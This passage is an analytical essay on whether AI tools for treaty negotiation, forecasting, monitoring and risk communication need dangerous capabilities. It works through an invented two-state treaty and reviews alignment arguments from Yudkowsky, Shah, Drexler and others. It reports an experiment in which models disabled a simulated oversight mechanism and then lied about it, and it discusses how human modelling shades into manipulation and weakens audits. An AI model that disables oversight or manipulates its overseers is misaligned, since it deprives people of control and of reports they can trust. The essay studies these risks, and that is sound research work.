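# Whether Governance-Support Tasks Require Dangerous General Capabilities

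## The four tasks and the abilities that make AI dangerous

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, agreements and institutions through which people try to limit the risks of artificial intelligence. Much of the work is ordinary diplomacy and administration. Officials negotiate terms, estimate what rivals will do, check that everyone complies with their agreements, and explain to the public why the effort is worthwhile. Some researchers hope that AI can do part of this work. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, recommends faster work on forecasting tools, automated negotiation and automated treaty verification.

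A governance-support task is a job in which AI helps people make, keep or check agreements about risky technology. The four considered here are negotiation support, strategic forecasting, monitoring and risk communication. The hope is that AI could do them without being dangerous itself. The objection is that bargaining requires strategic reasoning, forecasting a rival's actions requires a detailed understanding of how states and people behave, and explaining a risk so that people act on it requires persuasion. AI safety researchers count these abilities among those that could make AI dangerous.

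### An invented agreement

Diplomacy on AI has not got very far. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should decide on major military uses of AI, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A much stronger agreement exists only as a draft. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text for a coalition that the United States and China would lead, but they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

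Suppose two rival states that distrust each other, Ardia and Belmar, negotiate a treaty based on that draft. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps chips perform) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would break the ban. The treaty also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 high-end AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

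The two delegations have not yet agreed on a treaty because Ardia wants surprise inspections everywhere and Belmar wants its military data centres exempted. A negotiation-support system could take in both sides' positions, perhaps including private limits that neither would show the other, generate several thousand packages of terms, and estimate which ones both cabinets would accept. Forethought sees such tools as valuable when time is short, there are many parties, or the information is too sensitive to exchange openly.

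Ardia's government also wants to know whether Belmar would cheat, and how soon cheating would benefit it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leading and a following power and found that the time available for a response shrinks as computing power grows, because a secret project then reaches the frozen frontier sooner. In one worked example, cooperation is sustainable through month 18.9. Verified, matched safety research extends that to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. A strategic forecaster would estimate the inputs to such a model for the real Belmar.

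To verify compliance, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines chip supply records, mandatory reports, power consumption, intelligence gathering, inspections and whistleblowers, which is a lot of material for human analysts to read together. An AI system could compare these records and point inspectors to sites with inconsistencies. Inside a data centre, it might review the computing logs and report only a yes or no on compliance. Forethought suggests AI arms inspectors because parties could trust them not to leak what they see.

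Risk communication is needed at every stage. Belmar's parliament has to ratify the treaty, Ardia's chip companies lose money because of it, and voters in both countries hear that it is a trick by the other country. An AI system could draft explanations, answer legislators' questions and check claims from both sides of the debate.

### Safety through a small job

People who are optimistic about AI helpers of this kind often point to the limited size of their assignments. The entry *Task-directed AGI* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, states this idea carefully. Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. A task-directed AGI follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "genie" and contrasts it with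 a "sovereign", which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals.

Arbital gives several reasons why a genie might be safer. It can ask its user when an order is ambiguous. Its makers need to describe only one acceptable outcome, not all of human values. A bounded task has a defined goal, scope and end, so once the system reaches the end, it gains nothing from further effort. And because limited tasks do not require unlimited power, the makers can in principle limit the system's powers to what the tasks require.

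Whether a task is bounded depends a good deal on how the order is worded. "Find ten packages of terms that both delegations would prefer to no treaty, then stop" is bounded, but "Get the treaty signed" is open-ended because more pressure, favours and cunning always raise the chance of a signature a little. Monitoring is the least naturally bounded of the four tasks, since it continues for as long as the treaty does. Ardia would have to divide it into pieces, such as checking one site for one week.

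The last of Arbital's reasons, limited power, concerns the system's abilities, while the others concern its instructions. Limiting abilities is difficult because even a small job can require large ones, as one of the entry's subtypes shows. A "behaviorist genie" would understand the material world very well but model human minds barely or not at all. It might be able to inspect a chip, but it could hardly predict which clause Belmar's delegation will refuse. In the discussion beneath the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a system can carry out instructions without predicting its user well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed the idea of the task-directed AGI, replies that a cautious system could make a burrito without any view of what people would think about AI burrito-making in the long run. His reply seems right for that task, but the tasks in the treaty example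 are mostly about people.

Even a perfectly obedient genie poses one danger, which Arbital calls moral hazard. Its users hold unusual power for as long as they keep giving it orders, and they may give bad orders.

### The list of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm if someone misused it or if the system pursued aims of its own. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, drew up an early list for developers to test against. It has nine entries:

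- Cyber-offence: finding weaknesses in computer systems, writing code to exploit them, and avoiding detection once inside.
- Deception: constructing believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie will affect the person who hears it, and keeping track of what to hide.
- Persuasion and manipulation: changing what people believe, even towards falsehood, and getting them to do what they otherwise would not.
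- Political strategy: the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and use political influence among many parties.
- Weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones, including biological ones.
- Long-horizon planning: making plans of many dependent steps, in many fields, and adapting them when obstacles or opponents appear.
- AI development: building new AI systems with dangerous abilities, or greatly speeding up people who do dual-use work, meaning work that serves harmful ends as readily as good ones.
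- Situational awareness: telling training, testing and real use apart, and knowing facts about itself and its surroundings.
- Self-proliferation: breaking out of the computer system where it runs, earning money, renting computing power and operating copies elsewhere.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, has a shorter list because it covers only the abilities that could let AI systems escape human control. It still includes deception, persuasion, situational awareness and self-replication. It lists agentic capabilities (acting autonomously and carrying out plans) and oversight evasion (getting around monitoring) separately. The most important ability on the list for the treaty example is theory of mind, the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning. A system with this ability has a good human model, which is the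 part of its world model (its internal picture of how things work) that represents what people believe, want and will do.

Developers and regulators disagree about persuasion in particular. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation that the company calls exploratory. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among four risks that providers must always assess, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI left persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in an April 2025 update and said it would handle the risk through rules on model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. An AI system that negotiates or communicates risks may therefore come close to a dangerous capability on one company's list but be far from any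 on another's.

The table compares the four tasks with the abilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The comparison is a judgement about what each task seems to require, and does not yet consider evidence of how well AI performs it.

| Task | Nearest listed abilities | Use in the treaty between Ardia and Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation support | Political strategy, theory of mind, persuasion | Predicting which terms each cabinet will accept, and perhaps bringing them round |
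| Strategic forecasting | Political strategy, theory of mind, perhaps long-horizon planning | Estimating whether and when Belmar will cheat |
| Monitoring | Cyber-offence, knowledge of AI development, agentic capabilities | Finding hidden chips and recognising a forbidden training run |
| Risk communication | Persuasion, theory of mind | Explaining to parliaments and voters why the limit exists |

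The overlap is greatest in the social and strategic abilities. None of the four tasks requires self-proliferation or oversight evasion, which would help a system escape human control. A treaty mediator, for example, does not need to copy itself onto rented servers. The objection applies to these abilities only if they develop alongside the ones the tasks do require.

### Kind, level, and what else harm requires

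Arguments about this overlap often run three questions together, and the answers can differ.

Strategic forecasting uses the same kind of ability as political strategy, one of the dangerous capabilities, almost by definition. The example of political strategy that Shevlane and colleagues give is a model that scores highly in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations. But a match in kind shows little, because ordinary tasks can use the same kinds of ability as dangerous ones. For example, both a secretary arranging a difficult meeting and a spymaster use theory of mind.

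Google builds its framework around whether a task needs an ability at a dangerous level. Its "critical capability levels" are the lowest levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could open a path to severe harm. For manipulation, that means changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings so systematically and substantially that one would reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Software that answers a Belmar legislator's questions about FLOP thresholds could be very useful and stay far below that level, while software that reliably won over a hostile parliament would probably reach it.

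Experts disagree on which combination or level of abilities would allow a loss of control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Shevlane and colleagues add that users, hired workers or other AI systems can supply abilities that a model lacks. The dangerous level therefore depends partly on who is using the model. An intelligence service with its own strategists would need less from it than a lone criminal would.

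According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ability alone is not enough for loss of control. A system must have sufficient capabilities (ability), a propensity to use them harmfully (aim), and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity (access). Access covers the system's channels to the outside world and its permissions, and it matters more when the system is connected to something critical, such as a power grid or a financial network. As CSET describes, the EU's code similarly requires providers to consider a model's propensities and what its setting lets it do, as well as its capabilities.

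The harmful aim can come from a person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse, where people direct AI to do harm, from misalignment, where the system pursues something its makers did not intend. For example, Belmar's intelligence service could ask the negotiation system which Ardian delegate would be easiest to blackmail. The system could help with this without any goals of its own, using the same ability to model people that makes it a good mediator.

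Evidence for harmful aims that arise within the systems is harder to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties, some of them abilities and some tendencies, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. No study did well on whether its results would carry over to real use. The rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so it offers little reassurance about the systems of late 2026. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about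 it. The harmful behaviour followed from an ordinary goal with no limit on effort, and a bounded task ought to rule out such unlimited effort.

The four tasks look more dangerous than their modest descriptions suggest because of the access they involve. An AI mediator that knows both sides' secret limits, or an AI inspector that can see into every large data centre, has access that most chatbots never get, and the treaty itself would grant it.

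Shevlane and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment. This is compatible with the three conditions. Ability alone does not cause the harm, but a developer who cannot verify a model's aims or foresee who will use it has reason to act as if the other conditions might be met. Much of the disagreement over AI helpers is about whether to use "dangerous" in the first sense or as this rule of caution.

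### The objection as an argument

With those distinctions in place, the objection can take the form of four premises and a conclusion.

1. Negotiation support, strategic forecasting, monitoring and risk communication rely on abilities of the same kind as the listed dangerous capabilities, above all strategic planning, persuasion and detailed models of the world and of people.
2. An AI system needs those abilities at a dangerous level before its help makes a real difference to an agreement.
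3. Developers cannot give a system enough ability for these tasks without giving it high general capability, the broad competence that lets one model do well on many unrelated jobs, and general capability brings the other dangerous capabilities with it.
4. A bounded task does not reliably prevent harm from a system with dangerous capabilities, because aim and access can still come from the system's training, from its users or from the job.
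5. Therefore an AI system good enough at these tasks to matter is dangerous, and the world cannot count on safe AI helpers to govern dangerous AI.

Two lines of reasoning lead to the conclusion. Under premises 1 and 2, the job itself requires a dangerous ability, because a negotiator good enough to save the treaty is good enough to manipulate a government. Premise 3 supports the conclusion even if the mediator needs only mild persuasion, because the underlying model would also be good at hacking. Grey and Segerie raise the idea behind premise 3 as a possibility. They suggest that the same scaling that improves coding and writing might also enable deception and manipulation, and that a system that understands what people prefer might learn to manipulate those preferences.

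People reject different premises of the argument. Those who think narrow tools will suffice deny premise 3 and, for some tasks, premise 1. Others accept both but think premise 2 fails for a while, in what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a sweet spot, where AI can greatly help safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. The capability level that premise 2 requires depends on what counts as a real difference. It is very high if only a pivotal act counts, which is Yudkowsky's term for an action that drastically improves the situation, such as preventing anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. It may be much lower if a treaty that holds for an extra seven months counts.

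Both routes depend on premise 4, because if a fixed goal and narrow permissions kept a capable mediator harmless, Ardia and Belmar could use it no matter how good a strategist it was.

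## The case that the useful tasks need the dangerous abilities

Yudkowsky argued bluntly against relying on safe AI helpers in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that AI far smarter than people would kill everyone. Because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that a careful leader who builds only systems as harmless as a sponge would change little, because one of the others would build a harmful one.

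On this view, the careful leader needs a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He offers it as a mild overestimate of the power an AI would need to keep others from destroying the world within months or a few years, not as a recommendation.

### No weak pivotal acts

Yudkowsky denies that any act meets all of these conditions:

- The AI that carries it out is weak enough to be "passively safe", so that it could do no great harm even if its aims were wrong.
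- The act is strong enough to keep every other AI from destroying the world a year later.
- People cannot already do it without the AI.

A task shows what a weak AI makes possible only if people cannot already do it. A worldwide ban on large training runs might be strong enough, but governments could already sign one if they wanted to, so it does not qualify.

He argues that people have not solved the problem themselves because they face companies and states that want to keep building and are about as capable as they are. An AI that changes the outcome must therefore find plans that its users could not have found, and he thinks nothing with that ability is safe merely because it is weak. He argues that users also cannot protect themselves by checking the plan first, because if they can foresee all the effects of what an AI proposes, the AI is much weaker than people in that field. Developers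 cannot train the ability through millions of low-stakes attempts in a safe setting, because nobody gets a thousand failed tries at an act that changes the world. They also cannot train only the harmless uses of a skill, since a program that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

Suppose Ardia and Belmar use an AI mediator that only tidies up the clauses of their treaty. It would be safe, but it wouldn't change either cabinet's position. A mediator that found the argument and the side payment that would win over Belmar's hostile generals would matter a great deal, but it would have to understand those generals better than diplomats who have dealt with them for years. Yudkowsky counts an AI as dangerous once it can treat people as "manipulable machinery" and has any two-way channel to them. A mediator needs such a channel to do its job.

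Eight alignment researchers at Google's DeepMind responded to the list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Some disputed the point about checking, because it is often easier to verify an answer than to produce one. That seems right for part of the treaty work. A delegation can read a package of terms in an afternoon, even if finding those terms would have taken months. It is harder to check whether the package will survive five years of Belmar's domestic politics, which is closer to the kind of checking Yudkowsky has in mind.

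### Many small aids

Yudkowsky considers modest kinds of help, including one that amounts to risk communication. He imagines someone setting the then-unreleased GPT-4 loose on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything. He thinks this would be "cool" but would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

This argument judges the aid by whether it would be enough alone, as the term "pivotal act" requires. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* defines a pivotal act as one that could plausibly make the difference by itself between a future with nearly all of its possible value and one with nearly none. The definition is deliberately narrow, to stop people from invoking astronomical stakes and then switching to work that does not affect them. But nobody expects a forecast that warns Ardia's cabinet about a loophole to save the world by itself,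 and no single clause makes a treaty hold. Fifty weak acts could still be enough together, and Carlsmith argues in *AI for AI safety* (2025) that many small contributions may be enough.

Yudkowsky's argument covers the small aids only if they all fail against the same determined opponent. Sometimes they would. If Belmar's leaders want to race, better drafting, forecasting and public explanation will not get them to sign a treaty. But Forethought describes the obstacle as local incentives that keep groups from outcomes that would benefit everyone, such as going slowly enough with AI to be confident that it is safe. If Belmar would accept a pause but cannot see how to check on Ardia without exposing its own military secrets, it needs a way to check, and finding one does not require outwitting Belmar.

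A task that people cannot do now also does not necessarily require an AI that can out-think them, because people fail at jobs for reasons other than a lack of insight. Ardia may have forty analysts and enough inspection records to occupy four thousand. Belmar may refuse human inspectors because they remember what they see. An AI could help with both problems with no more insight than an ordinary analyst.

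The DeepMind researchers were divided on this. Of the five comments on the claim that narrow AI is insufficient, two agreed, one disagreed because narrow AI could help people cooperate, and two disagreed in principle but called the use of somewhat narrow systems an unsolved problem. Three of the four comments on weak pivotal acts accepted Yudkowsky's claim conditionally, for example if "pivotal act" means one discrete action that flips the gameboard. Most of the team rejected the idea that the danger would end that way. One wrote that explaining the risks of misalignment or devising better regulation would be a better use of an AGI than a pivotal act. These are anonymous opinions from eight colleagues and do not settle the question. One of the cruxes the team listed was whether global cooperation is so difficult that it would require powerful new technology deployed by an AGI.

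The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch accepts that no weak act by a single agent would suffice. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) he proposes that many institutions each bring about part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which different states and companies secure the internet and install devices that would shut down any hardware running rogue AI. He thinks a distributed process would be safer than one laboratory acting alone and would frighten other laboratories less. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that proposals sound less scary when they are vague, and that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, another commenter doubted that slight nudges to the status quo could be enough,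 because humanity is so far from treating the problem seriously.

Yudkowsky's complaint about vagueness is a fair criticism of Critch's example, but less so of the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, which includes numerical limits and inspections. That draft would also take many institutions to carry out.

### How a model of people weakens an audit

In a second argument, which does not depend on pivotal acts, Kumar and Garrabrant advise caution about any advanced AI that relies on a model of human preferences, approval or thinking (*Thoughts on Human Models*, 2019). They distinguish what people want on reflection from what people approve of when they see it. An AI that learns from approval may become good at providing the second but not the first.

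Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers run it on invented city data, and it returns sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments. If the AI knows only about transport, a plan that looks good is strong evidence of a good plan. If the AI also knows what people find convincing, that evidence is weaker, because the knowledge behind the plan overlaps with the judgement the engineers use to check it. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independence in the audit. They compare it to an exam, where the score of a student who studied past papers instead of the subject reflects skill at passing exams rather than knowledge of the subject.

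Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose an AI drafts inspection schemes for Ardia and Belmar, 30% of its drafts are sound, and the experts who review them approve 90% of the sound ones. If the AI knows nothing about the experts, they might approve 10% of the unsound drafts. The chance that an approved draft is sound is then 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. If the AI has learned what impresses the experts, they might approve 60% of the unsound drafts, and the chance falls to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%. The chance would return to about 79% if the AI's understanding of people also raised the share of sound drafts from 30% to 72%.

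Removing the human model would not completely solve the problem. Engineers reject flawed designs and adjust the system, so over many rounds they may select a system that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker than the pressure on a system that models its judges while it works.

They also worry about bugs. A small engineering mistake produces a system slightly different from the intended one, so every system close to the intended one should be safe. They write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". To predict which clause Belmar's chief delegate will refuse, a mediator must estimate what she fears, what she already believes and what evidence would change her mind. If the goal changes from "find terms she will like" to "find wording she will not see through", nearly everything else in the system can stay the same. Information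 about human values also makes other bugs worse. If a bug reverses a program's scoring, a puzzle solver will solve puzzles badly, but a program scored on a detailed account of what people value would aim at what they most want to avoid.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not think these arguments are decisive. They conclude that developers should either model people very well or not at all, and should choose early.

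### An AI that does not understand people

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI designed to understand machines but not minds. Its makers would restrict it to a short list of approved models of minds. They would hope to keep it from manipulating its programmers, and perhaps to make it harder for the AI to improve itself. They would also avoid "mind crime", the mistreatment of people simulated in enough detail to suffer.

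The entry sketches two ways to build an AI that limits how it models people. Developers could design the AI to notice when a problem is becoming one about minds and fall back on an approved, simplified model. Or they could use only algorithms they fully understand, and shape the AI's abilities so that it has little skill with people. Both approaches require a reliable way to tell when the AI has started to model a person, including when it models something that people only partly affect. If human monitors have to approve each new topic, they might receive a request every second.

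A behaviorist genie would be bad by design at negotiating the treaty between Ardia and Belmar and at persuading voters. It could not predict which clauses Belmar will refuse or work out what a worried voter misunderstands about the treaty, let alone change the voter's mind. In strategic forecasting, it could estimate how many chips Belmar's power stations could run, but it could not judge whether Belmar intends to cheat. It would do best at monitoring, where it could examine chips, heat and electricity use. Even there, it would miss some tricks, because an operator hiding a forbidden training run among ordinary jobs considers what inspectors will notice, and the AI cannot think about the operator.

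Arbital nevertheless counts the design among the few that might be both safer and capable of "game-changing achievements". Those achievements would be technological, so if the entry is right, the safest restricted AI to build would help by making things and would be close to useless for helping people agree.

A commenter on the entry gives two reasons to doubt that anyone will need this design soon. First, they would find it shocking if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety, unless the world or a dominant group were already very well coordinated. But AI helpers are supposed to make coordination easier, so they are needed before the world is well coordinated. Second, the commenter doubts that the restriction makes control much easier, because an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it, which would probably cause trouble in some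 other way.

### Shah's reply and the problem of oversight

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah made the most thorough reply to Kumar and Garrabrant. He argues that each bit of information about what people want halves the number of ways an AI might behave, so twenty bits are enough to pick out one behaviour from about a million. The most useful systems gather and correctly interpret the most bits, and a system that has gathered many of them understands people well, whether or not its makers intended it to. He illustrates this with the difference between Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and the AI companion in the film *Her*. He also doubts that an AI could execute a pivotal act without considering how society would react. In his view, the users of an AI that didn't consider this would have to supply the plan, and the AI could contribute only some narrow technical power.

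Shah's reply challenges Kumar and Garrabrant's advice, but it supports the claim that useful tasks need dangerous abilities. He is more emphatic than they are that useful AI must model people. He differs from them mainly on what to do about it. He would accept that AI systems will contain human models and work on making them safe.

Garrabrant and Shah took this up again in a recorded conversation in 2021. By then Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had become that they make an AI harder to oversee. He said that with twenty years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that models people to help them from one that models them to manipulate them. Shah agreed the second distinction is harder to draw, though he was much more optimistic about oversight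 in general. He expected overseers could, for example, examine a model's internal concepts or test how it would have behaved in other circumstances.

Oversight has a drawback, however, because it teaches the AI about its overseers. If they reward only results, such as a correct answer in physics, the AI may learn little about them. If they also judge how it reached the answer, it learns what they consider good reasoning. Shah guessed that judging the process might increase the information about humans in a physics system tenfold, a number he admitted he had made up. For sales or marketing, he guessed an increase of about 1%, because the task is already full of information about people.

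Negotiation support and risk communication are much closer to sales than to physics. Developers of a physics system can choose between overseeing it closely and keeping it ignorant of people. A treaty mediator has to understand people, so its developers have every reason to oversee its reasoning as closely as they can. If Garrabrant is right, even then they will not be able to tell whether the mediator is understanding Belmar's delegates or manipulating them.

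Shah also conceded that people plausibly should not build AI for tasks that call for a lot of human modelling, since those tasks are close to manipulation. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he did not think an AI's ignorance of people would protect anyone for long, because a very capable physics system seeking more resources would have a reason to learn about the people around it and could do so quickly.

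Neither man had experimental evidence, and the dispute concerns systems that developers might still choose to train without human data. Kumar and Garrabrant had already said that an AI trained on human text and video is far more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated world. Large language models learn from human text, so Shah's premise holds for them from the start, and only the question of oversight remains open.

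### Skills that serve threats as well as promises

A third argument comes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe and his colleagues, who raised it against their own proposal for "cooperative AI", a field that would build AI to help people and machines cooperate. They think cooperation depends on understanding the other party, communicating credibly and making commitments. All three also help with coercion, or getting something from others through threats or force.

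Suppose Ardia's system works out that Belmar's president needs a treaty before an election in March. Ardia could offer an early signing on interim terms, which would suit both countries. It could also stall until the last week of February and then double its demands.

The ability to help a state communicate credibly can just as easily be used to deceive. If Belmar has closed a secret data centre and wants Ardia to believe it, an AI adviser might conclude that Ardia will ignore a minister's statement but trust satellite images together with a surprise visit. If Belmar had not closed the site, it could use the same advice to decide which evidence to fake.

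Commitment needs some arithmetic. Each country can pause its AI development or race, and the table gives invented values for the outcomes, Ardia's first.

| | Belmar pauses | Belmar races |
|---|---|---|
| Ardia pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ardia races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country gains 1 by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and better information does not solve it. Now suppose Ardia can bind itself to pause if and only if Belmar pauses. Belmar then gets 3 if it pauses and 1 if it races, so it pauses. But Ardia could use the same device to bind itself to pause only if Belmar pauses and also hands over assets worth 1.5. Belmar then gets 1.5 if it complies and 1 if it races, so it complies, and Ardia gets 4.5. An AI that is good at designing commitments would also be good at finding the largest demand Belmar would accept, which here is just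 under 2.

Dafoe and his colleagues reply to their own argument by looking for skills and institutions that favour cooperation. One candidate is a contract that needs both signatures. If neither country can bind itself alone, Belmar can refuse to pay and offer an even deal, which Ardia should accept because it gives Ardia 3, while racing gives it 1. Trusted mediators and tamper-proof sensors also favour honest messages. The researchers expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out when everyone has them, while gains in cooperation add up.

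That reply depends on the skills being widely shared. If only Ardia has the better system, nothing offsets its advantage. The comparison with chess also holds only if the skills serve the parties, and a mediator could use its understanding of both countries for aims of its own. A treaty needs some coercion in any case, because countries that expect no penalty for cheating have less reason to comply. Dafoe and his colleagues note that punishment is often critical to keeping cooperation going, which makes it hard to train cooperative skills without coercive ones.

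### Leaving the governing to people

Those who find these arguments convincing tend to conclude that people should do the governing themselves, before the dangerous systems exist. MIRI (2026) considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and its Technical Governance Team works on an international agreement to prohibit building it. The online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) credits the same team with help on a draft treaty. Such an agreement does not need an AI smarter than its negotiators, because officials already know how to use chip records, inspections and whistleblowers.

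This fits Yudkowsky's 2022 argument better than it may seem to. He wrote that restraint by the powerful only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere, but he did not say that stopping that progress would take an AI. A treaty that satisfied him would have to limit chips and algorithms as well as the largest training runs.

MIRI expects weak AIs to show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", so a program might be excellent at reading inspection logs and very bad at politics. The argument about pivotal acts is compatible with Ardia using such a program. It implies only that the program won't supply what the politics lacks. People working without much help from AI have not yet created the political will for a strong treaty, and if will is what's missing, a safe program may do little about it. But if part of the trouble is too few analysts, or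 secrets that neither side dares to show a human inspector, refusing all help from AI would mean giving up tools that these arguments do not show to be dangerous.

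## The case that narrow tools can do the work

The easy case for AI help is a program that reads inspection logs well but has no grasp of politics. Proponents of narrow tools think developers can split even a negotiation into tasks, none of which requires a dangerous system.

The engineer Eric Drexler developed this claim in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that developers build products that perform tasks, and he objects to the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals like an idealised human decision-maker. AI can take over the tasks that make up AI research, so AI services could help people develop further services, and AI could improve very fast without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler calls the eventual result comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that can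 together do what people expect of a general AI, including developing new services on demand. Some services may be agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal, but the others do not depend on them. In one of his examples, a translation service could become far better than any human translator and still only translate.

"Narrow" is a slightly misleading word here, because Drexler argues that extensive knowledge of the world improves a translator and is compatible with a safe focus on translating. He also wants AI to include predictive models of what people approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant would keep such models out of advanced AI unless developers could build them very well. Drexler therefore accepts much of the objection's first premise, that the useful tasks rely on the same kinds of ability as the dangerous ones, but he denies that high intelligence implies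 the pursuit of broad goals.

### Dividing a negotiation and an inspection

Drexler's example of divided planning is engineering design, which he thinks people can split into subtasks that do not resemble the work of an agent. For the treaty between Ardia and Belmar, the same pattern might produce five services in place of one mediator:

- One turns each delegation's papers into a list of priorities, which the delegation corrects.
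- One generates packages of terms and has no information about any person.
- One estimates the probability that each cabinet would accept a given package.
- One searches a package for loopholes.
- One drafts the text in both languages.

Officials decide which packages go forward and choose the final one. Each service returns its output and stops. Only the acceptance estimator requires a detailed model of people, and it sends no messages to anyone in Belmar.

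Inspection is easier to split into separate tasks. One service could reconcile chip sales with declared stocks, another could compare a site's power consumption with its declared work, and others could classify computing jobs from logs and rank sites for a visit. None of these services needs to model anyone's beliefs unless an operator is disguising a job. Ardia and Belmar could also buy two log classifiers from competing developers and investigate wherever the results differ.

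Drexler also distinguishes between training an adviser by rewarding it for the final result and by rewarding it for accurate predictions. Suppose Ardia's cabinet must choose between package A, worth 60 to Ardia, and package B, worth 50. A neutral report leaves the cabinet evenly split, so the expected result is 55. A report that unfairly runs down B and raises the chance of A to 90% has an expected result of 59, so rewarding the adviser for the final result favours such reports. If developers instead reward it for accurately estimating what would follow from each package if the cabinet chose it, running down B lowers its reward. Drexler concludes that people can have highly optimised advice without optimising it for acceptance. He concedes that competition may still favour appealing messages, since a cabinet might prefer to buy the adviser whose reports it enjoys reading.

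### Drexler on rival powers

In a later essay, *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler applies this outlook to an AI arms race between great powers and gives the outcomes rough values. If both powers seek security through defence, each gets 95. If only one seeks dominance, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek dominance, each faces a gamble between 100 and −100. He thinks governments end up in that gamble largely because they assume stable mutual defence is technically impossible. Advanced AI could make such defence possible by designing and deploying defensive weapons in huge numbers, together with inspection systems that confirm their limits without exposing other secrets.

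He thinks a power that sees this possibility should press its rival towards an arrangement that benefits both. He prefers warnings about what will follow anyway, such as the danger of continuing to race, to threats of a punishment that the threatening side may not want to carry out. He takes this distinction from the strategist Thomas Schelling.

Drexler values dominance at 100 and cooperation at 95, which leaves a small temptation to cheat that inspection could remove. Suppose that discovery of a secret bid for dominance returns both powers to the arms race, and that the race is an even gamble worth 0 on average. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, cheating is worth 100(1 − q), which falls below 95 once q exceeds 5%, so even poor inspection would be enough. This result depends heavily on the small gap between the two values, which Drexler admits may undervalue the joys of crushing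 an adversary. If cooperation were worth only 70, inspectors would have to catch more than 30% of attempts.

The essay fits badly with the idea of narrow tools. It relies on AI that can produce superhumanly deep strategic analysis, persuasive enough to move a rival's institutions, and Drexler writes that advanced AI resources in the right positions "can thwart anything". AI that strong might satisfy Yudkowsky's demand for an act that changes the outcome. But its safety would have to come entirely from how people divide and direct it, because it would be too capable to be safe through weakness.

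### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed an AI system that would be intelligent without being an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They expect it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and support research on building smarter AI safely. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

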